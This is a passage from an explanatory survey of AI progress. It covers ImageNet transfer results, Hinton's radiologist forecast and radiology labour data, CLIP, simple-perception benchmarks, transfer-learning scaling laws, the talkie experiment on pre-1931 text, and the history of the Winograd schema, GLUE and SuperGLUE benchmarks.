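Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019) took 16 networks and adapted each to 12 other image collections, including pets, food, cars and aircraft. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other collections was 0.96 when they retrained the whole network, and 0.99 when they retrained only its last layer. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicts the other exactly.)

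Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) repeated the exercise with six image collections assembled to solve practical problems, including pictures from wildlife cameras, satellite images, diseased cassava leaves and scans of the retina. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 57% to 83%, but on several of the six tasks, networks with higher ImageNet scores did not consistently do better. Altering the training pictures, for example by cropping or recolouring them, sometimes improved results when using a better network did not.

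The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of pictures. Most of the collections in the 2019 study came from the web, like ImageNet, and show one object near the middle of a well-lit photograph. An improvement that helps a network tell two breeds of terrier apart should also help with a collection of pets, but it may not help with a night-time picture in which a deer fills a corner of the frame. Any reasonable ImageNet network also has filters for edges and textures, and for some practical tasks these may be nearly all that transfers. In that case, the extra accuracy of the later networks would come from details that matter only for web photographs.

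Progress on ImageNet therefore reflected progress on some other vision tasks, but not on all of them. A forecaster could reasonably have used it to predict that phones would soon sort holiday pictures, but would have needed results on medical scans to predict how well models would read those.

### The forecast about radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

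In 2017 Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues reported that CheXNet, a convolutional network, was better than radiologists at finding pneumonia on chest X-rays. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, CheXNet scored 0.435, while four radiologists averaged 0.387. The test had 420 X-rays, and the radiologists had no access to the patients' histories, which they would normally consult.

Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 how such a result can fail at another hospital. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, it ranked the sick patient higher 93% of the time at those hospitals, but only 82% at a third hospital. About one in three X-rays from one of the training hospitals showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. Networks could tell the two hospitals' X-rays apart almost perfectly,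 so recognising the hospital could help them predict pneumonia.

Later systems passed stricter tests. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each breast-screening X-ray. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång, randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which software rated the risk and most low-risk images went to a single radiologist. Screening with the software found 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings. This is strong evidence that the software is useful, but a radiologist still read the images.

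Reading any scan for any possible disease is much harder. In 2025 Datta and colleagues tested specialists, trainees and AI models on 50 difficult cases. Specialists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best of the AI models, 30%. A few months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51%, above the trainees. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0% on questions about medical images. It scored 61.5 at marking where a finding was on an image, compared with 81.8 for a dedicated system.

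As a forecast of ability, Hinton's prediction was right about some narrow tasks but wrong about radiology as a whole within five years. Based on the evidence above, even the ten years he allowed for looks too short.

The forecast about jobs was much less accurate. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US radiology programmes had offered a record 1,208 training posts that year, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, and hospitals were struggling to fill vacancies, although US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. In Europe, 48% of the radiologists who answered a professional society's 2024 survey used AI, up from 20% in 2018.

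These figures are consistent with Hinton's claim about ability, because they could occur even if machines read every scan better than people. In a study of three Vancouver hospitals, radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, performing procedures and talking to other doctors. By the last section's formula for research time, automating all interpretation would let a radiologist handle at most 1 / (1 − 0.36), or about 1.6 times, as many patients. If cheaper and faster scans led doctors to order 60% more of them, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before. The law also usually requires a doctor to sign the report.

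Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. But his advice to stop training radiologists depended on the claim about jobs, and following it would have worsened the present shortage of radiologists.

### Learning from captions

A network trained on ImageNet can choose only among 1,000 labels. In 2021 Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI removed this limit with CLIP, which they trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. Training adjusts both so that a picture's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a phrase for each possible label, such as "a photo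 of a hammer", and CLIP picks the phrase whose numbers are closest to the photograph's.

CLIP matched an older network, ResNet-101, on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labelled photographs. It did far better than ResNet-101 on other pictures of the same kinds of object.

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Recht's new photographs | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
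| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |

Two systems with the same ImageNet score can differ by 40 points on ObjectNet. The comparison also weakens the view that image networks are inherently brittle. Fang and colleagues found in 2022 that the variety of the training pictures explained most of CLIP's advantage and that the captions themselves added little. Captions mattered because they made it possible to train on hundreds of millions of pictures without labelling them by hand.

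However, CLIP correctly identified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an easy dataset on which much simpler programs do better. Its training data contained almost no similar images.

Developers later connected image networks of this kind to language models. In these multimodal models, the image network turns a picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the words of a question. The same model can then attempt a count, a comparison or an explanation, depending on what the user asks.

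### Simple perception in 2025 and 2026

Multimodal models have done well on university-level questions about diagrams while failing at tasks small children can do. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) tested models on pictures of circles, triangles and other simple shapes, and found that they performed well below people. Every model got worse as the problems grew larger.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 388 questions that need little language, based on children's textbooks and visual tests. Some involve following a line through a tangle to the right bin, or counting the blocks in a pile. Adults scored 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7% overall and 20.5% on counting blocks. On a 20-question version, most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini was about 20 points behind six-year-olds. The children came from one school, with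 20 in each age group, so these comparisons are approximate.

Chen's team suggests that the models turn what they see into words too early. A person follows a line through a crossing by eye, but a model tends to describe the route ("it curves down and runs along the bottom") and loses track of which line it was following. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on the models' written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect how they reached their answers.

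Scores rose quickly during the year. *ResVision* (2026) reports that a newer model, Kimi K3, scored about 55% on BabyVision when it answered directly, and 80% to 82% with a method for resizing the picture and inspecting parts of it more closely. Many of its errors therefore came from how it inspected the picture, which developers could fix without retraining the model.

Rasheed and colleagues compared six leading systems with people and with specialised programs on 55 vision benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra was the strongest overall.

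| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is in a picture | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Reading text | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions | 89.6 | 94.1 |

Recognition shows the largest gap in the table, eleven years after the announcements of human-level performance. Rasheed's team preferred benchmarks that still had room for improvement, so the tests are much harder for machines than ImageNet. Even so, one model now does many jobs that used to need separate programs. Astra beat the specialised systems at finding objects and tracing their outlines in still images, but it was far behind them at precise measurement. In reconstructing a scene in three dimensions, for example, even the best of the six systems had 2.3 times the specialised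 system's error.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) contains 2,876 questions that people find easy. Astra again came first, but it solved only 65.6% of them, even though it needed only one correct answer in three attempts. It solved 27.5% of the counting questions. Asked how many rings in a picture matched the colour of a marked one, it answered 56, 78 and 121. The correct answer was 106. In a comic, it read the misspelled word "cirto" as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three attempts. It had apparently taken another shortcut by relying on what speech bubbles of that shape usually contain.

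These scores are low partly by design. Su and colleagues kept a question only if three people had all answered it correctly, and then removed the questions that models could already answer reliably. People therefore score 100%, and the models' scores don't measure how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

The selection of questions probably explains most of the difference between Astra's 27.5% on counting here and its 82.7% in Rasheed's comparison. A shopkeeper could not tell from either figure whether Astra could count the stock on her shelves. She would have to test it on photographs of them, and test it again after someone had rearranged the shelves.

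## Transfer learning: how knowledge from one task is reused in another

Most of the game-playing and tuning systems of the 2010s learned each new task from scratch. Image networks were a partial exception, because developers often pretrained them on ImageNet and then adapted them to other images, which is called transfer learning. Language models have since made transfer work between much less similar tasks, though researchers disagree about how much of the improvement comes from transfer and how much from memorisation.

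### Defining and measuring transfer

Pan and Yang (2010), in *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, define the term using two others. A domain is a set of possible inputs together with the probability of each one. A task is a set of possible outputs together with the rule that links inputs to outputs, which the system has to learn from examples. In symbols,

domain = {X, P(X)} and task = {Y, P(Y|X)}

where X stands for the inputs, Y for the outputs, and P(Y|X) for the probability of each output given an input. Transfer learning uses knowledge from a source domain and task to improve learning in a target domain and task, when the domain, the task or both have changed.

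A program that sorts English news articles by topic faces a new domain if it has to sort French ones, and a new task if it has to use ten topics instead of two. ObjectNet's photographs of hammers on beds were a new domain for image networks, because the pictures were unusual but the correct label was still "hammer". The card game where a king went from 10 points to 13 was a new task, because the cards stayed the same but the right answers changed.

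Transfer can help a learner start better, learn faster or reach a better final result. In this invented example, a company wants a program that can tell whether a kettle review is positive. The table shows the program's accuracy.

| Kettle reviews used in training | No earlier training | First trained on toaster reviews | First trained on horror-film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 45% |
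| 100 | 60% | 80% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 87% | 70% |
| 3,000 | 86% | 89% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 91% | 89% |

After training on toaster reviews, the program starts 20 points higher on kettle reviews and finishes one point higher. It also reaches 80% after 100 kettle reviews, instead of the 1,000 it needs without earlier training. Horror-film reviews cause negative transfer, because the program learns from them that "shocking" is a compliment and then needs 3,000 kettle reviews to reach 80%.

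Negative transfer, which Pan and Yang associate with unrelated sources and targets, also occurs between tasks that look similar. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compares pretrained models of physical systems with models of the same size trained from scratch. Pretraining made the results worse in 15 of 40 combinations of model design and equation, and the average effect was a loss of 2.3%.

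Whether transfer is negative can also depend on the amount of data. In the robot experiments of *UniWAM* (2026), adding videos filmed from a person's point of view made robots worse at unfamiliar tasks when the dataset was small. The paper suggests that the visible differences between human and robot bodies hinder transfer at first, and that a large dataset may let a model learn what the two have in common.

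### Copying layers in a vision network

The first layer of an image network nearly always detects edges and patches of colour, whatever pictures it was trained on, while the last layer is specific to its labels. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested where the change from general to specific happens. They randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network into a new one, kept those weights fixed and trained the remaining layers on the other half of the categories.

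The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell slightly when the team copied three layers, and further when it copied between four and seven. As a control, the team copied layers from a network and retrained the rest on the same categories as before. Accuracy still fell, especially with four or five copied layers, because neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training and retraining only the upper layers could not restore that fit. This problem had almost gone with six or seven copied layers, where most of the loss in transfer came from features that were too specific to the old categories.

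Letting the copied layers continue to learn removed the loss. The networks were then on average 1.6% more accurate than networks trained only on the target half, even though that half had about 645,000 photographs. Control networks that trained for just as long did not show this gain, so it came from transfer rather than longer training.

Yosinski and colleagues also divided ImageNet into man-made and natural things, to make the halves as different as possible. Features transferred less well between these halves, but even features from a distant task could be better than random ones.

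This method stores knowledge as a set of filters. It works best when the old and new tasks use similar kinds of pictures, and each new task requires a new final layer and new labelled examples.

### Fine-tuning a language model

With language models, developers usually transfer the whole network. A company might take a pretrained model and continue training it on a few thousand customer letters paired with good replies. The model's knowledge of grammar, manners and the world is spread across its weights, and fine-tuning may change all of them.

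Fine-tuning can also destroy old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting, because the model uses the same weights for many tasks. Training on customer letters favours any change to the weights that reduces errors on those letters. If the change also makes the model worse at French, nothing in the training corrects it, because the examples contain no French.

Mixing old examples into the new training prevents a model from forgetting what it learned earlier, but requires more computation. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) first trained models on material such as computer code or artificial strings of nested brackets, then on ordinary text. The models forgot what they had learned in the first stage unless the researchers kept mixing its data into the second. But keeping the old skills did not make the models significantly better at ordinary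 language, so forgetting was probably not the main reason the first stage had helped so little.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a fact without teaching it what follows from the fact. A model fine-tuned on the statement that Ann is Bob's mother may be unable to name Ann's son. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports experiments with invented information that the models could not have seen in pretraining. Models sometimes generalised better when the information was in the prompt than when they learned it through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked better when its data also included conclusions that models had drawn from information in the prompt.

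The narrowness therefore depends partly on how developers present the facts. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first memorised facts with a special symbol in place of a meaningful question. After training on 50 of these facts for each type of relation, phrased as ordinary prompts, they could retrieve other memorised facts in response to such prompts.

More pretraining doesn't always make fine-tuning easier. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that some models adapted less well after very long pretraining. Its theoretical analysis predicts that the effect is largest when pretraining and the later task pull the weights in different directions.

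### One network for many tasks

Another way to avoid forgetting is to train on all the tasks together. In 2022 DeepMind did this with Gato, a network that learned 604 tasks. With a single set of weights, Gato played Atari games, captioned photographs, held conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind converted words, pictures and joystick movements into one kind of sequence, and trained Gato to continue recorded examples, many of them from systems that were each expert at one task. On more than 450 tasks, Gato reached at least half the expert's score.

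Gato used a single network to learn 604 tasks, which had previously needed hundreds of networks. This does not prove transfer, because the network could have learned each task without help from the others. To test for transfer, DeepMind left a few tasks out of training and then fine-tuned Gato on a small number of demonstrations. The earlier training helped with some of these tasks but not with Boxing, an Atari game, even though Gato had trained on many other Atari games.

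Tasks that share a network can also compete for its weights. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured this for human languages. They compared a model trained on one language with a model trained on an equal mixture of two, and calculated

transfer score = (2d − b) / d

Here d is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the one-language model trained on, 42 billion, and b is the number the two-language model needed to predict the target language equally well. Only half of b is in the target language, so if the second language has no effect, b is 84 billion and the score is 0. If the second language helps and b is 63 billion, the score is 0.5. If it interferes and b is 105 billion, the score is −0.5.

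English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and close relatives such as Swedish and Norwegian helped each other. But the average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a writing system and −0.39 for other pairs, so most combinations involved some interference. One language could also help another without benefiting in return. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest, so individual scores are less reliable than the general pattern.

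Larger models suffered less from interference. The team estimated that covering four times as many languages without losing quality requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language, a reduction that comes from transfer.

### In-context learning and next-word prediction

If a prompt contains three English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English sentence, a large language model will usually translate the fourth into French. Its weights don't change, but the examples affect the result because the network uses all the earlier words when it calculates the next one.

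In-context learning leaves the model unchanged, so it can't overwrite old skills, but the user has to supply the examples again in each new conversation. The prompt can hold only a limited amount of text, and a model that saw almost no French in pretraining won't learn the language from three sentences.

The method works because predicting the next word involves many different tasks. A model needs geography to continue "The capital of Peru is", and working out who the murderer is helps it continue the last page of a detective story. The internet also contains recipes, court judgments, worked sums and sentences with their translations, and the same training objective rewards improvement on all of them. Pretraining therefore resembles Gato's training on a far larger scale, except that nobody has to list the tasks.

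Text also contains descriptions of tasks. An image network with 1,000 outputs needs a new last layer before it can use other labels. A language model doesn't, because its outputs are words, which can express almost any answer. A user can add "Translate this into French" or "Is this review positive?" to the same text and get a different kind of output. In Pan and Yang's terms, the description of the task becomes part of the input X, so separate tasks become one task with varied inputs. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 produced rough summaries of articles when researchers added "TL;DR:" at the end, because people on the internet often write a summary after those letters.

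This explanation also suggests that transfer should be weak for skills people rarely describe in writing, such as judging how hard to grip an egg, because next-word prediction gives a model little practice at them.

### A scaling law for transfer

The kettle example measured transfer in examples saved. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used the same unit to ask how much Python, a programming language, a model can do without if it has already read English. They trained some models only on Python, and pretrained others on English text before fine-tuning them on Python. The "effective data transferred" is the additional Python that a model trained from scratch would have needed to match the pretrained one. When Python was scarce, the results fitted a simple formula:

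D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, both in characters. N is the number of weights in the model, excluding those for vocabulary and word positions. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, roughly the length of a short novel, D_T is 19,000 × 9.68 × 774, or about 142 million characters. Training on English was worth about 475 times as much Python as the model received.

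| Weights in the model | Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Effective data transferred (characters) | Multiple of the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 40 million | 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 400 million | 300,000 | 341 million | 1,140 |

These figures are approximate. A graph in the paper marks the first case as about 1,000 times, twice what the formula gives.

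Hernandez and colleagues found that making a model ten times as large multiplies transfer by 2.4, while using ten times as much fine-tuning data multiplies it by only 1.5. Pretraining is most valuable when examples are scarce, and larger models benefit more from it. This was encouraging for anyone who hoped that general models would learn rare tasks, though the study tested only one pair of languages.

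Hernandez and colleagues also found a case where pretraining was harmful. Models with a million weights did better when trained from scratch if they had more than about 100 million characters of Python to learn from. The pretrained versions never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of their size could use well. The researchers call this ossification, and compare it to an athlete who took up a sport late and can't lose bad habits.

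Later studies have confirmed that fine-tuning saves data, but the formula's details vary. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applied the formula to recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Pretraining saved data on all six tasks tested, but smaller models tended to save relatively more, the opposite of the result for Python. Longpre and colleagues found an effect similar to ossification. A multilingual model fine-tuned on one language was ahead at first, but a model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

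Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used a different formula that includes the amount of pretraining:

loss = (A / p^α + G) / f^β + E

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the target text. In the formula, p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the part of the loss that no training can remove. A, α and β are constants fitted to each collection of text. As p grows, A / p^α shrinks towards zero, but G remains. Barnett calls G the transfer gap, because only fine-tuning can reduce the loss that it causes.

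He fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on five collections. The gap, G, was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for an encyclopedia of invented people. With unlimited pretraining and 100 fine-tuning examples, the formula gives an avoidable loss of about 0.13 for the mathematics papers and 1.46 for the encyclopedia. One reason may be that a model can learn most of what it needs to predict a new mathematics paper from other mathematics papers, while the internet contains no biographies of the invented people.

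A small gap can be misleading. The genome of a cat had a gap of only 0.55, smaller than a statistics textbook's, probably because genetic sequences look nearly random to the model, so it had little to learn.

Barnett suggests that the gap from internet text to work for which data are scarce, such as general-purpose robotics, may largely determine how hard that work is to automate. If the gap is small, progress in language models will carry over to such work. If it is large, someone will have to collect data for each kind of work, and forecasts based on language models will predict automation too early. His experiments used one model size and mostly text, so they don't show how large the gap is.

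### Transfer or recall

A pretrained model clearly needs fewer examples to learn a new task, so these models transfer in Pan and Yang's sense. The main dispute is over how far they can go beyond their training data. Goertzel's "closed-scope" view is that they can't go far. The opposite view is that a model trained on enough text learns general skills and can apply them to tasks that nobody has written about.

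A model can score well on an ordinary test either because it transferred knowledge from another task or because its training data already included examples of the tested task. Hernandez and colleagues met this problem because their English text might have contained some Python. Without fine-tuning, their larger models did about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If the text had contained that much Python, adding the same amount again should have doubled the effective data. Instead, the effective data increased 4.5 times, so they concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from English.

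The model's training data included Barnett's collection of emails from the company Enron but not his collection of mathematics papers, which appeared later. If recall explained most of the benefit of pretraining, the emails should have had the smaller gap. Their gap was 0.60, more than three times that of the mathematics papers. This is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the size of the gap also depends on how predictable a text is.

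*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, 2026) suggests that models can keep their abilities when they lose their memory of particular texts. Alemohammad fine-tuned models on text they had generated. Their benchmark results stayed the same or improved, while the amount of training text he could extract from them word for word fell by more than 95%. The models were therefore not simply looking up stored passages. But they could still have relied on methods learned from many similar examples, and Alemohammad thinks this training strengthens what a model already knows.

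The most direct approach is to control what the model reads. The artificial language in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) has 250 words in five categories. The test uses pairs of words that never occur together in training, although each word occurs in other pairs. A model should therefore succeed only if it has learned which categories go together, rather than just memorised pairs. *LECAT* (2026) found signs that existing models' grasp of categories depended on their training text, but that text was too varied to show why. Its researchers therefore trained a small model from scratch and added facts about invented things, such as "pezzdens", which are fast, so that they knew everything the model had read about them.

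Such experiments are clean but small. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger one, which tests how far a model is limited to what it was trained on. The model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, decades before Python appeared in 1991. The researchers gave talkie and several smaller models of the same kind a standard programming test, with a few Python functions in the prompt as examples. They compared each model with one of the same design trained on the modern web, which includes code.

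The old-text models did far worse than their twins, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a slightly altered copy of an example. In the most impressive case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

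Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the models had 100 attempts at each problem and needed only one success, so a model could have found a one-character change by luck. The experiment is stronger evidence about the twins, whose advantage shows that models of this size got most of their ability to program from reading modern text, much of it presumably code, and very little from general skill with language and numbers.

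The comparison isn't perfectly fair to talkie, because scanning errors in old books make them harder to learn from. In a separate experiment, models trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on versions typed out by hand, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The filtering also missed some later text, since talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Even so, talkie did about as well as its twin on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy, so poor data can't easily explain the whole difference in programming ability.

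The results so far suggest that models go beyond their data, but not very far at this size. The systems people now use are much larger than talkie, but improvement with size is slow, so it is unclear how much further beyond their data they can go. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a model at the level of GPT-3 and estimated that enough old text survives to train one at the level of the original ChatGPT. If that model could write a working 20-line program after seeing a few short examples, it would be hard to maintain that language models only repeat what is on the internet.

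## Language understanding: why it was called an obstacle and how the tests fell

Talkie, a language model trained on old text, could hardly program, but it did about as well on tests of basic language understanding as a matching model trained on modern text. Many researchers once expected language understanding to come much later, because they thought a machine would need most of human intelligence before it could understand ordinary sentences. They therefore saw language as both the main obstacle to general AI and a good test for it.

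### What one word can require

Bar-Hillel based his 1960 case against fully automatic translation on the sentence "The box was in the pen." In his story a boy has just found his lost toy box, and a reader knows the pen is a playpen because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens. Bar-Hillel thought a program could choose the right meaning only if its makers gave it an encyclopedia of such facts, and he dismissed that idea as a fantasy.

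Pronouns raise the same difficulty. Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. To tell which group is meant, the reader has to know why officials refuse permits.

Other sentences require knowledge of physics or social custom. If a sack of potatoes is on top of a bag of flour and "it" has to be moved first, "it" is the sack. If Bob paid for Charlie's college education and Charlie acts as though it never happened, "he is very ungrateful" describes Charlie and "he is very hurt" describes Bob. Someone from a country where college is nearly free might find the college example less obvious.

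Researchers concluded from such examples that language would be among the last abilities machines acquired, because it depends on the others, and that a machine that understood language would therefore already have the others. Both conclusions assume that a machine has to resolve a pronoun the way a reader does.

### Why word counts fail on a Winograd schema

Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such sentence pairs in 2010. He published a fuller version with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012 as the Winograd Schema Challenge. Its best-known pair is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "large". "It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second.

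Suppose a program counts how often each noun appears near each adjective in a large collection of text and picks the noun with the higher count. The counts here are invented.

| | Near "large" | Near "small" |
|---|---|---|
| Trophy | 100 | 40 |
| Suitcase | 300 | 200 |

The program answers "suitcase" both times, so it gets one sentence right and the other wrong. The same happens with any clue that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the nearest noun. Testers pick one sentence from each pair at random, so these clues work half the time, no better than guessing. A reader can get both right by knowing that an object has to be smaller than its container.

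Levesque's rules also excluded pairs that word counts can solve. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is too easy, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The rules made good pairs hard to write. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Davis wrote most of the collection himself, at about three pairs an hour. Even so, a later check found that simple associations reveal the answer to 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set.

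This reasoning rules out counting pairs of words, but a language model uses much richer statistics. It can replace "it" with each noun in turn and compare the probabilities of the two resulting sentences. Its training text contains many accounts of things that were too big for a bag, a car or a doorway, and these may be enough to make the right sentence more probable.

### Four tests and their dates

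Researchers built three more tests while machines were catching up on the first.

| Test | Design | Human score | Early machine score | Later machine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge (2012) | 273 sentences in the standard set | 92.1% | 57.1% (2018) | 90.1% (November 2019) |
| GLUE (2018) | Average of nine tasks | 87.1 | 63.7 (2018) | 88.4 (July 2019) |
| SuperGLUE (2019) | Average of eight harder tasks | 89.8 | 71.5 (2019) | 89.9 (December 2020) |
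| WinoGrande (2019) | About 44,000 sentences with a blank to fill | 94.0% | 59.4% to 79.1% (2019) | 91.3% (2021) |

The Winograd Schema Challenge was held as a contest only once, in 2016. Six programs tried 60 pronoun problems, and the best got 58% right. Most of the other programs relied on stored facts that covered the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. The 57.1% in the table is the score of the first program to beat chance on the whole standard set. Pretrained models reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% six months later. The human score of 92.1% comes from a study of 143 of the schemas. People scored only 86.5% in another study, so 90.1% is roughly human level.

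GLUE covers more kinds of language task, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included tasks with little training data to favour systems that can reuse what they learned elsewhere.

GLUE therefore tested both transfer and language, which sceptics had listed as separate gaps, and pretraining narrowed both. The score rose from 63.7 without pretraining on whole sentences to 72.8 with OpenAI's first GPT model and 80.2 with Google's BERT. On one inference task with only 2,500 training examples, accuracy rose from about 56%, close to guessing, to 86.3% in a little over a year.

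GLUE also came with a diagnostic set of sentence pairs that isolate particular difficulties, such as double negatives. On a scale where guessing scores 0, people scored 0.80. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best models still scored 0.42 on this set when models overtook people on the main GLUE score. The paper's replacement for GLUE, also called SuperGLUE, kept two of the hardest GLUE tasks and added longer passages and questions.

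On 29 December 2020, Microsoft's DeBERTa became the first single model to pass the human average on SuperGLUE. A combination of several DeBERTa models reached 90.3 a week later. *DeBERTa* (2020) calls this "an important milestone toward general AI" but says the model does not understand language as well as people do.

The lead was less solid than it looked. The combined model beat people on only three of the eight tasks, all reading comprehension, and lost on the other five. Most of its advantage came from one task, MultiRC, in which a reader marks which of several answers to a question are true. Without MultiRC, people would have been ahead by about 0.7 points. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) notes that the MultiRC human score came from four people, whose pay was not reported. On ReCoRD, another of the three, workers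 earned about $3.60 an hour. For six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, counting its two diagnostic sets, the human score is based on only 100 examples per task.

The ranking also depends on how the scores are averaged. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) uses the geometric mean, which penalises a weak result on any one task, and puts people back in front by 88.7 to 87.6. The change comes mainly from including the two diagnostic sets, which the official average leaves out. On the eight main tasks alone, DeBERTa would stay slightly ahead with either average.

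Such a result supports the claim that machines had become roughly as good as hurried, non-expert readers at a particular group of tasks, but the names of the tests encouraged people to claim more. Mitchell borrows the term "wishful mnemonics" for labels that describe a program by the human ability its makers hope for, and applies it to benchmarks such as GLUE, the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". Headlines then announced that computers were getting better than people at reading.

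### Making the schemas harder

A score of 90% on the original schemas could mean that models had acquired common sense, or that the sentences still contained clues to the answer. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to find out which in *WinoGrande* by removing the clues automatically. They paid online workers to write 77,000 questions and kept the 53,000 that other workers found clear and could not answer by word association.

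They then used 6,000 of these to fine-tune a language model, which converted each remaining sentence into a list of numbers. From these numbers alone, 64 very simple classifiers predicted the answers. If more than three-quarters of them were right about a sentence, it probably contained a clue that gave away the answer without any reasoning, so Sakaguchi's team removed the easiest such sentences and repeated the process. This left 12,282 sentences. One discarded sentence was about a monkey that loved the balls and ignored the blocks because it found "them" exciting. "Exciting" is a positive word and so goes with the balls, which the monkey loved. Many other sentences had the same pattern.

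The best model scored 79.1%, 15 points below people, which suggests that clues had inflated the earlier scores. But Kocijan and colleagues found that the filter had left more than half the remaining questions without their twin, which had been the main protection against guessing. Some questions were also badly written, including one that says a tablecloth is square and then asks which thing was square.

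Machines soon regained most of the lost accuracy. A model with extra training on several common-sense tests scored 91.3% in 2021, slightly below people. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, given a few examples in the prompt. *WinoWhat* (2025) rewords the questions without changing their meaning, and the models it tests did worse on the new versions. This suggests that they had not relied only on facts about trophies and suitcases.

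### What the schemas failed to measure

Davis and Morgenstern, two of the challenge's creators, helped write Kocijan's account of its defeat. They concede that the challenge did not do what they had intended. It was easy for people and easy to score, but a system could pass it without being able to use common sense reliably elsewhere. They had assumed that a machine would need everyday knowledge to resolve these pronouns because people use it to do so.

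In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to warn Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for the one kind of sentence used in the Winograd Schema Challenge without solving the general problem of understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve the challenge. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

A 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues attributed part of the success to lenient scoring, leftover clues and training text that gave answers away. Scoring each sentence separately is lenient because a program that gives the same answer to both sentences in a pair still gets one right. If it solves 80% of the pairs and does this on the rest, it gets 90% of the sentences right but only 80% of the complete pairs. When Elazar's team corrected for these problems, scores dropped considerably.

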